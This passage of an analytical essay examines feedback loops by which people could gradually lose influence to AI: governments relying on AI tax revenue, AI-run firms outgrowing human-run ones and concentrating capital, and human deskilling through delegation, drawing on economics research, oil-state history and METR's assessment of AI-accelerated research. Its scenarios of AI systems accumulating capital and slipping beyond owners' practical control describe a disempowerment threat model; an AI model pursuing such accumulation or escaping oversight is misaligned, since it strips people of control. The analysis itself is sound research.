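Consumption taxes could also fail eventually. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use much of their income for purposes other than human consumption. For people to benefit, governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of tax rate as an optimal harvesting problem, in which taking more this year gives people more to live on but leaves less capital to grow for later years.

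Suppose AI capital worth 100 units grows to 120 in a year, after the AI systems have spent some on their own goals. The government takes a fixed percentage of the 120 units for people, and the AI systems reinvest the rest. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate for people equals the rate at which they discount the future, commonly about 4% a year, regardless of how productive the AI is or what goals it has. If people are less willing to wait for a larger income, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%.

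| Tax rate | Yearly growth of AI capital | People's income in the first year | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 19.8 | 81.3 |
| 11% | 6.8% | 13.2 | 25.5 | 49.2 |

At either rate, people could become very rich by today's standards. But they would own none of the capital and live entirely on the tax, which is an extreme form of relative disempowerment. The model also assumes that the government can collect the tax and wants to spend it on people, an assumption the fiscal loop calls into question. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI outside human control would allow anyone to tax it. The harvesting model doesn't answer this, because it only addresses how much to tax and assumes the power to do so.

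The second step of the loop, the shift from taxing wages to taxing AI profits, has a more immediate problem. Korinek and Lockwood point out that an AI company that reinvests most of its surplus may show little taxable profit under current law. A government could therefore lose its wage tax revenue without gaining much from AI. It might then be less able to serve its citizens because it was short of money, rather than because it depended on AI revenue.

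### Would the tax base shrink?

ITIF doubts that any of this will be necessary. It calculates how far labor's share of income would have to fall before US tax revenue dropped below its starting level. The model starts with revenue of $4.7 trillion, a labor share of 57% and an average tax rate of 17% on labor income, and assumes the economy grows at its 2004–2024 average rate.

In this model, revenue falls below $4.7 trillion only if the labor share drops to about 52% within a year. For revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. Labor's share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year over the last 73 years, and ITIF considers such a collapse close to implausible.

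Some of ITIF's assumptions make its conclusion harder to reach. It assumes that governments collect no extra tax on the profits that replace lost wages, and that AI doesn't speed up economic growth. But the starting figures imply growth of about 4% a year, roughly twice the US economy's inflation-adjusted growth rate in that period. The model therefore seems to include inflation in growth, and a government that collected the same number of dollars ten years later could buy much less with them. With 2% growth, the labor share would have to fall only to about 39% by the tenth year instead of 21%, though even that would be an enormous change.

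The model is also a poor test of the fiscal loop, because citizens' leverage depends on their share of the revenue as well as the total. In ITIF's model, wage taxes supply about 57% of revenue at the start. In the tenth-year case, total revenue is about the same, but wage taxes supply only about a third of it. Citizens could therefore lose much of their leverage even if public finances stayed stable. ITIF argues more convincingly from history that labor's share may never fall that far, in which case the fiscal loop would hardly start.

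### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the most forceful case that governments would neglect people they no longer needed. They compare oil to AI that can replace most workers. Both take immense capital to exploit, a few companies and states are likely to control them, and whoever collects the income needs little work from other people. A state that gets most of its income from such a resource, rather than from taxing its citizens, is called a rentier state. Many rentier states have done worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

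Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce a return and can affect who holds power. Good schools raise future tax revenue, and generous benefits help a company attract skilled staff. If AI did the work, neither investment would bring a return. They use the same reasoning to answer the argument that some jobs are safe because people will always prefer a human. A government with no use for educated workers would have less reason to fund schools, even though parents may well want human teachers.

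They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI could do that work too. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share of revenue to oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

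The argument is weakest when applied to democracies. Democratic politicians need votes even if voters pay little tax, as Drago and Laine's own second reason implies. A change in the sources of revenue doesn't by itself make it safe for politicians to disappoint voters. For the curse to take hold in a democracy, something else would have to make it safe, such as control over information or a credible threat by AI firms to leave.

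### Does paying tax give people a voice?

Scholars have long linked taxes to political rights. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, describes how monarchs in early modern Europe gave up some authority to parliaments in exchange for the power to raise new taxes. Charles Tilly, whose work on European states Kulveit and colleagues draw on, argued that rulers who also needed soldiers and labor from their subjects had to create more responsive institutions. Beblawi and Luciani applied the reverse reasoning to oil states in 1987. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to bargain with them, and it can use its oil income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

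Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the European half of this story, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong, not where a weak ruler had to beg for money. England developed constitutional government because its rulers could demand large contributions from their most privileged subjects, according to a summary of this research, SSN's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake*. If that's right, ordinary people's ability to withhold tax may matter less than the state's ability to tax the powerful, and a government that could tax AI firms heavily would be in a better position than the comparison with oil states suggests.

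### What happened in oil states

Oil-rich countries are less democratic than others on average, but that doesn't prove that oil is the cause, since some of them might have been autocracies anyway. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to address this by following countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, only eight showed the pattern that the resource curse predicts.

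In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the result held only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Haber and Menaldo missed this gap because they compared oil states with their own past, when those states were even less democratic.

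Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the profits. Foreign companies had kept most of them until governments nationalized their oil industries or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove this was the cause, but it fits the rentier theory well, because the theory concerns the government's income, not how much oil is in the ground. For the same reason, AI profits that stay with private companies wouldn't create a rentier state, though a successful tax on AI might.

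The effect they found is modest. In one of their estimates, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the change is dated from 1984 instead of 1980. They also cite research finding that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. The lack of effect on democracies is the most important limit on the comparison with AI, because many of the countries where AI may soon provide a large share of tax revenue are established democracies.

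Better evidence that oil revenue itself matters comes from countries where it declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among the countries studied. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive.

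A government that loses a large part of its income is weaker in many ways, so these countries may have changed partly because their rulers no longer had enough money to stay in power. Even so, the results suggest that the political effects of oil money are at least partly reversible. The reversal came from a fall in production that no government had chosen. Drago and Laine point out that AI doesn't run out, so an AI economy might never go through a similar fall.

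Rulers with oil money also have a good deal of choice in how they spend it. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had oil and gas income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and that Oman's rulers did so for this reason. If they are right, automated police could matter more than the source of a government's revenue, because they could remove the fear that led rulers to spend oil money on ordinary people.

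Norway is the usual example of a democracy that escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest and capable civil service, before it found oil. It now holds more than $1.7 trillion of oil wealth in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. Research by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, suggests that Norway fits a wider pattern, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

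But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its economy depends on Norwegians' work, so it is much closer to the first column of the invented budget than to the second. Its example shows that strong institutions can manage a large windfall, but not what they would do if the government hardly needed its citizens' taxes or labor.

Oil states also provide no evidence about the last step of the fiscal loop. Geology and world prices largely determine how much a country can earn from oil, so ignoring citizens does little to increase that amount. But a government could increase its future dependence on AI revenue by giving AI companies cheaper land and power, lighter regulation or lower taxes. Testing that step requires a country whose revenue depends on firms that respond to such incentives.

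### Ireland and the Apple case

Ireland, a democracy, is such a country. For decades it has used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. In 2023, corporation tax brought in about €24 billion, or 27% of Irish tax revenue. Ten companies paid just over half of that corporation tax, which was about one-seventh of all Irish tax revenue.

In August 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax benefits worth up to €13 billion, and ordered the government to recover the money. This was nearly twice Ireland's annual corporation tax revenue at the time. Although the ruling entitled the government to the money, it appealed, as did Apple. The government won in the EU's General Court in 2020, but the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in 2024.

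The fiscal loop predicts something like this, because a government that relies on a few companies that could relocate may give up a large one-time payment to protect the taxes it expects from them later. But Michael Noonan, the finance minister in 2016, said the government wanted to defend its tax system, give businesses certainty and resist EU interference in national taxation. A government might appeal for those reasons even if it had little corporation tax to lose.

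Ireland adopted its low-tax policy long before it became so dependent on corporation tax, which supplied only about 15% of tax revenue in 2016. Dependence therefore can't explain why the policy began, though it may help explain why it has lasted. Much of the later increase in revenue came from multinationals that moved intellectual property to Ireland when international tax rules changed, but the policy and the revenue could also have reinforced each other.

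There is much less sign that Ireland has come to neglect its citizens. Elections remain competitive, and the multinationals' taxes have helped pay for public services. In October 2021, after initially holding out, the government also gave up its low tax rate for large multinationals when it joined an international agreement on a minimum tax of 15%. A country that depends on a few firms can still agree to raise their taxes when many other governments act together.

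Ireland's experience therefore supports the claim that governments protect firms they depend on, but not the claim that governments stop listening to voters. It only partly tests the second claim, because the same multinationals employ many Irish people, who vote and pay income tax. AI-run firms might pay just as much tax while employing almost nobody.

AI companies could also have more leverage than Apple. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments create separate legal and regulatory rules for AI firms because they want economic growth and fear falling behind rival countries. The firms absorb much of the rest of the economy. They can then cut off a country's access to AI that its businesses need, which would be equivalent to a national strike. Carvalho considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic, and it depends on a few companies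 staying well ahead of their competitors. If countries could easily switch to another supplier, a threat to withdraw service would be much weaker.

### A reason to tax AI

Lost wage taxes would also set off a balancing response. If AI companies were earning record profits, those profits would be an obvious source of revenue for a government with a growing deficit. Taxing them would leave AI companies with less to reinvest, and AI's share of income would grow more slowly.

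Weinzierl expects governments to find taxing capital income easier than economic theory suggests. Many economists advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital because doing so discourages investment, yet most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks these taxes help make the political and economic system legitimate, and that the case for them would become stronger if the owners of AI grew vastly richer than everyone else. He adds that losing some investment would matter little in a very abundant economy.

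Competition between countries discourages this response. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed AI to pay for a universal basic income might fall behind one that didn't, and ITIF warns that higher taxes on capital would slow AI adoption and weaken the United States against China. The Irish case suggests that these worries can influence a democracy, but that an international agreement can reduce them.

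For now, the fiscal loop is probably weak in most rich democracies. Taxes on wages still supply much of their revenue, and the evidence that governments neglect people they don't tax comes mainly from autocracies. Each cycle would also take years, because tax laws and voting patterns change slowly. The loop could strengthen if labor's share of income fell substantially and a few AI firms paid most of the taxes.

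A successful tax on AI might make a government more dependent on revenue from AI. Suppose AI profits rise by $100 billion. A government that taxes them at 10% gains $10 billion, and one that taxes them at 40% gains $40 billion. The higher tax does more to slow AI firms' growth and can pay for more public services, but it also gives the government four times as much to gain from each further rise in their profits.

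## Faster growth and reinvestment by AI-run firms

How soon a government comes to depend on AI revenue depends partly on how fast AI-run firms grow. An AI-run firm is one in which AI makes the main operating and investment decisions, whoever owns it. If AI makes better decisions than human managers, or equally good ones for less money, these firms could earn more on each dollar of capital and reinvest the difference. The proposed loop is:

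1. AI-run firms earn higher returns than other firms.
2. They have more to reinvest, so their capital grows faster.
3. AI therefore directs a growing share of the economy's capital, and people direct less of it.
4. The larger share brings AI-run firms cheaper funding, more data or better AI, which raises their returns again.

Without the fourth step, this is ordinary compounding, which could still reduce people's share to almost nothing if it went on for long enough.

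### Who runs a firm and who owns it

Arguments about AI and capital often mix up three situations, in which different people lose influence.

| Situation | Who decides | Who gets the profit | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm uses a lot of AI | Human managers | Human owners | Workers whose tasks AI takes over |
| AI runs a firm that people own | AI, within limits set by the owners | Human owners | Workers and managers, and also owners if they can't follow or correct the AI's decisions |
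| AI systems own assets | AI | AI | People in general |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on AI in its research, but human researchers remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* So Anthropic's growth may reduce some workers' influence, but it increases other people's.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for firms that AI runs and people own. This "A-corp" could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, currently requires company directors to be human. A firm could follow this rule and still be run by AI in practice if its human board approved whatever the AI recommended.

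Arbel and colleagues expect badly organized A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. Those goals would generally be set by the firms' top AI managers. The owners' aims would matter only to the extent that the owners could choose and replace those managers.

Most people would lose little direct say if AI replaced the executives of the companies in their pension fund, because they have almost none now. Executives and large investors would lose much more. If AI systems could own assets, people would lose the profits as well as control over decisions. The law doesn't currently let AI systems own assets, but a firm that never pays dividends and whose owners never intervene would have nearly the same effect.

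### How a growth gap compounds

The growth gap, written *d*, is the difference between the growth rates of the capital held by AI-run firms and of all other capital. If *s* is the AI-run share of capital, then

d*s*/d*t* = *d* · *s*(1 − *s*).

The share held by AI-run firms rises slowly at first because they have little capital to reinvest. It rises fastest when it reaches one half, then slows because there is less left to gain.

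The ratio of AI-run capital to other capital grows at the constant rate *d*. When AI-run firms hold 10% of all capital, the ratio is 1 to 9, so it has to grow ninefold for them to reach half. That takes ln 9/*d*, or about 2.2/*d*, years. Going from half to 90% requires another ninefold increase, which takes the same time.

| Growth gap | Years from 10% to half | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
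| 2 percentage points | 110 | 220 |
| 5 percentage points | 44 | 88 |
| 10 percentage points | 22 | 44 |

People can lose ground relative to AI even while human-run firms grow. Suppose AI-run firms start with 10 units of capital and human-run firms with 90, and their capital grows at continuously compounded rates of 13% and 3% a year. After 22 years, each group has about 174 units. The human-run firms' capital has nearly doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to half.

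Total capital also grows faster as its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. In the same example, its growth rate rises from 4% to 8% a year even though neither group of firms grows any faster. Something similar has happened to AI companies' revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by 10 times, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Accelerating growth is therefore not good evidence that a gap is widening.

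If the gap in growth rates is constant, people's loss of share doesn't speed up the process. Suppose AI-run firms hold half of all capital and grow 10 percentage points faster per year than human-run firms, and a government moves 5% of all capital back to human-run firms. AI-run firms regain their half in two years and continue as before. If the gap disappeared, their share would stay where it was. A constant gap is therefore closer to a steady outside pressure than to a strong feedback loop, although compounding makes its effect very large.

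The loop is stronger if the gap in growth rates widens as AI-run firms gain share. Suppose the gap is always one-fifth of their share, so it is 2 percentage points when the share is 10% and 10 points when the share is 50%. AI-run firms then take about 51 years to grow from 10% to 50%, and another 15 to reach 90%. With a constant gap of 2 points, each of these steps would take about 110 years.

### Can AI run a business?

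There is little evidence yet on whether AI-run firms would grow faster. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), AI models managed a simulated vending machine business that started with $500. The best model ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule.

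Anthropic ran a similar experiment, Project Vend, with real customers in 2025. Claude managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering requests. It lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

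AI has improved a lot since then, so these failures are a poor guide to what it could do now. The tests also didn't measure whether AI-run firms grow faster than human-run ones. A shop that sells snacks to the staff of an AI company has no real competitors and little to reinvest in. A proper test would give AI-run and human-run firms the same money in the same markets and follow them for years. It would also have to count the firms that failed, because if AI makes it cheap to start thousands of firms, a few could grow very fast while AI-run capital as a whole did no better than other capital.

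### What could widen the gap

Funding is the simplest way for a larger share to raise returns. Todd points out that when AI companies earn more revenue, they can buy more computing power, which helps them make better AI and earn still more. But competition from freely available models keeps prices down, so customers get part of the benefit. If those customers are human-run firms, they also grow faster, which narrows the gap in growth.

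Information could have a similar effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A café manager, for example, knows the neighborhood's tastes better than head office does. If head office owned the café, she would also have less reason to learn more, because she couldn't use the knowledge to earn a living after a falling-out with head office. AI can turn much of this local knowledge into data and process far more data than a human executive could.

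Their model compares a head office that owns everything with local managers who own their own branches. Let α be the fraction of the extra value from a manager's effort that she could produce without head office, and λ the factor by which coordination across branches multiplies that value. Once local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could produce 20% of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the value by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less local autonomy, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Each branch that joins a firm could also give the firm's AI more to coordinate. But large firms have this advantage whether or not people still run them.

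The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* argues that AI would remove the usual limit on a firm's size, because an AI manager can copy itself instead of spreading its attention over too many problems. The firm that grows fastest by reinvesting its profits could then take over one market after another until it owned everything worth owning. Good management alone wouldn't be enough for this, since copies of the same AI could make the same mistake everywhere and governments can block mergers.

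The best evidence for the fourth step comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range for the overall speed-up in capabilities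 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what one measures. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In a July note, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate that an eightfold increase in code would increase research as a whole by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding. The estimate assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

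Outsiders can't fully check the findings. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

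When AI speeds up AI research, its abilities improve in a self-reinforcing loop. Whether this also widens the growth gap depends on who can use the better models. Customers can keep up if a developer sells its best models to everyone, but a developer that keeps them to itself could run businesses with better AI than anyone else can buy and use the profits to extend its lead. METR identified three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026 and not released. A company might hold models back for many reasons, including safety, but a long delay between internal use and release would strengthen this part of the loop.

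### Who ends up owning the capital

Even if AI made every firm equally productive, ownership could still become concentrated because some people save more than others. Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980). Households in his model differ in patience (the return they need before they will put off spending) and can't borrow against future wages.

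Suppose one family will save only if it earns at least 3% a year, and every other family needs at least 5%. While capital earns 6%, they all save. The return falls as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 5%, the other families start to spend their savings, but the first family keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. In the long run, the first family owns all the capital and the others live on wages.

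In Becker's result, capital eventually stops accumulating because each additional machine per worker is less useful than the last, and families who lose their capital still have wages. Both depend on the need for labor. How far this protection extends depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ), which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

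With a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1 − 1/σ), where *K*/*L* is capital per worker. The exponent is negative if σ is below 1 and positive if it is above 1. If capital starts with 40% of income, its share changes as follows:

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| 10 times as much | 6% | 40% | 68% |
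| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, accumulation corrects itself, because the return on capital falls faster than the amount of capital rises. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. They argue that the economist Thomas Piketty was therefore wrong to claim in 2013 that capital accumulation had always tended to widen inequality. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports them, at least for the United States, because it finds that capital has not been an easy substitute for labor there.

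But Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to make Piketty right about the future. If robots can build and operate other robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce. The share of income going to capital owners can then rise toward 100%, and saving more no longer raises other people's wages. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person gets everything), could settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

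Inequality would continue to grow if rich people saved more or earned higher returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that returns might be equal, because everyone would have about equally good AI advisers. Each fortune would then grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. Trammell and Patel reply that some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Even if returns were equal, differences in saving would be enough to increase inequality, as in Becker's model. An heir who wastes a fortune today can get a job, but in a fully automated economy the family might never recover.

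Albrecht, who thinks labor's share of income could level off at 30% to 50%, objects that the essay jumps from capital easily replacing labor to labor earning almost nothing. For labor's share to reach zero, either people must be useless at every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labor income forever. Capital can grow without limit only if it keeps earning more than the return its owners require, no matter how much capital already exists. Any lasting shortage of land or energy would prevent that. Labor's share will also depend a good deal on whether some tasks stay hard to automate.

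Albrecht also points out that fast progress makes machines obsolete. Suppose an investor buys a $100,000 robot with money that could have earned 5% elsewhere. If the robot loses a tenth of its value in a year, it has to earn $15,000 that year to be worth buying. If better robots cut its value in half, it has to earn $55,000. AI-run firms may own more of the equipment that goes out of date fastest, so they could be very profitable before depreciation and still grow only slightly faster than other firms.

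Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a way in which accumulation could become self-reinforcing. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As they grow richer they save a larger part of it, and they accept a lower return on their wealth. AI projects that used to pay too little then become worth funding. In the long run, the return that owners require is

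*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*),

where *W* is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is how strongly they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6%, owners require 6% when θ*W* is close to zero, 4% when it is 0.5 and 2% when it is 2.

This loop can give an economy two stable long-run states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot, separated by a threshold. Below the threshold, returns on capital are too low for investors to keep adding to it. Above it, the extra wealth makes further investment worthwhile until AI runs into limits such as the supply of power and data. Investors who judged returns correctly would never move the economy from the low state to the high one, but a period of excessive optimism could, if investors built enough before noticing their mistake. The data centers would remain after share prices fell.

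Workers in Caballero's high-capital state earn higher wages but a smaller share of income. If their share would be 60% without AI, it falls to 30% when AI does as much work as people and to 12% when AI does four times as much. The loop disappears if θ is zero, because owners then require the same return however rich they become. Caballero's figures are illustrative, not calibrated to a real economy, so the model shows that such a threshold is possible but not how close any country is to it.

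### What owners can still control

Becker, Trammell and Patel, and Caballero all assume that humans own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Trammell and Patel that their conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. He accepts that it follows if people keep the capital, can still make sensible decisions about it, and live under governments that respect property without limit. But he sees little reason to expect any of these conditions to hold once AI has replaced all labor. If AI systems could own property, those that sought the highest returns would eventually hold nearly all of it.

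Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). His main example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and much of the political power at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became a minor force within one or two centuries. New forms of capital, such as factories, grew much faster than farmland, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Landowners couldn't buy a share of every new business, just as an ordinary investor today can't buy a share of every startup.

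Millidge argues that existing owners would have to capture all of the new value to keep their position. Even if only 1% went to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners' share would shrink geometrically. He is right that it would shrink, but the speed depends on how much of the new value goes to newcomers. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and existing owners keep the capital they already have. If newcomers get 1% of the new value, the original owners' share takes about 138 doublings to fall by half, which is more growth than any economy is likely to see. If newcomers get 50%, the original owners' share halves in two to three doublings and falls to 10% after eight. Millidge thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value, which would make their share fall even faster.

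Newcomers who displace today's owners would reduce human influence as a whole only if AI systems could build up capital of their own. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people, and under current law most of what today's owners lost would go to other people, such as company founders, which would only shift influence from some people to others. Millidge sees little economic reason to create AI agents that act independently of people over the long term, though he thinks mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy could produce them.

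In a LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader pointed out that the heirs of the nobility still seem to do very well, and another replied that this is true only of a small group of surviving British titles. Heirs doing well wouldn't refute Millidge's argument, because he expects many people to become richer while their share of the economy shrinks.

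His last argument applies even if people keep all their shares. Managers know far more about a company than its investors, and care more about it than someone who owns a small part of hundreds of companies. Millidge expects this difference to grow if the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners and work in industries the owners don't understand. People could then lose practical control of their companies long before they stopped owning them.

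Shareholders, however, have powers that don't require them to understand the business. They can elect new directors, replace one AI manager with another, sell their shares or demand dividends. They can also use a second AI to check the first. These powers are weaker if every available AI gives similar advice, or if overruling the AI is expensive, as it is for the company board in 80,000 Hours' scenario. Ownership still gives people a legal right to intervene, which is much more than most workers have.

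That right depends on a state that will enforce it. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines a wartime government that wants factories whose wealthy owners have no army and do no necessary work. It could take their shares without disrupting production, since the same AI systems would keep doing the same jobs. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that ordinary people could keep some power after their labor lost its value. They suggest that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, and that societies could deliberately keep a limited amount of that ability widely shared, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. Mowshowitz, citing Kulveit, expects people's share of the capacity for violence to fall toward zero as well.

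Owners can slow the growth of AI-run capital most directly by taking dividends. If a firm could grow by 13% a year and its owners withdrew 10 percentage points of that to spend, it would grow by only 3%, the same rate as the human-run firms in the earlier example. But these owners would fall behind those who reinvested everything, and as in Becker's model, capital would gradually pass to the people least inclined to spend it. If the fastest-growing firms were also those whose owners interfered least, more and more of the economy would belong to people who could direct AI-run firms but seldom did.

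## Delegation to AI and the loss of human skill

An owner's right to overrule an AI manager is worth little if she can no longer tell a good decision from a bad one. People could lose that ability without any change in wages, taxes or ownership, through a loop that starts with delegation, which means handing AI a task or decision that a person would otherwise have carried out:

1. AI does a task better than a person, so she delegates it.
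2. She practices the task less.
3. Her skill declines.
4. AI's advantage over her grows, even if the AI hasn't improved, so she delegates more.

The fourth step, which was absent in the hammer factory, completes the feedback loop. People delegate more when the AI is much better than they are, and that gap widens as their own skills decline.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill that someone used to have. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practicing the skill again. A student who has relied on AI from the start has no earlier skill to recover, so her problem is harder to notice and to fix.

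*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms that keep workers as a backup for AI. It points out that more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practice it. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and fails on 100, and a practiced worker catches 90 of the failures. Ten errors get through. A better AI fails on only 10 cases, but the worker now gets a tenth of the practice and catches 5. Five errors get through, so the firm is better off even though its worker has become much worse at the job. The firm could have her do some cases herself to maintain her skill, but that would slow the work today, and she might take the skill to another employer.

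### What experiments have found

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI and 25.3% of those they examined with it.

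The loop predicts this pattern. After a few months with the AI, the doctors did better with it than without it, so they had a good reason to keep using it, even though they had done even better before they had it. But the two periods involved different patients, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The rate with AI was also lower than the original rate, which is hard to explain if only the doctors' unaided skill changed. The study didn't test whether the lost skill would return with practice.

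*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Over four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice, one group could ask GPT-4 anything, a second used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. Students who could ask GPT-4 anything did about 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that didn't allow AI. Students who got hints did even better on the practice problems, and about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

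The same underlying model harmed learning in one form but not in the other. Students who used the tutoring version learned about as much as students with no AI, so it didn't produce a lasting gain either. The students were studying the material for the exam, so the 17% shortfall mostly reflects a failure to learn rather than forgetting, which isn't deskilling in the strict sense.

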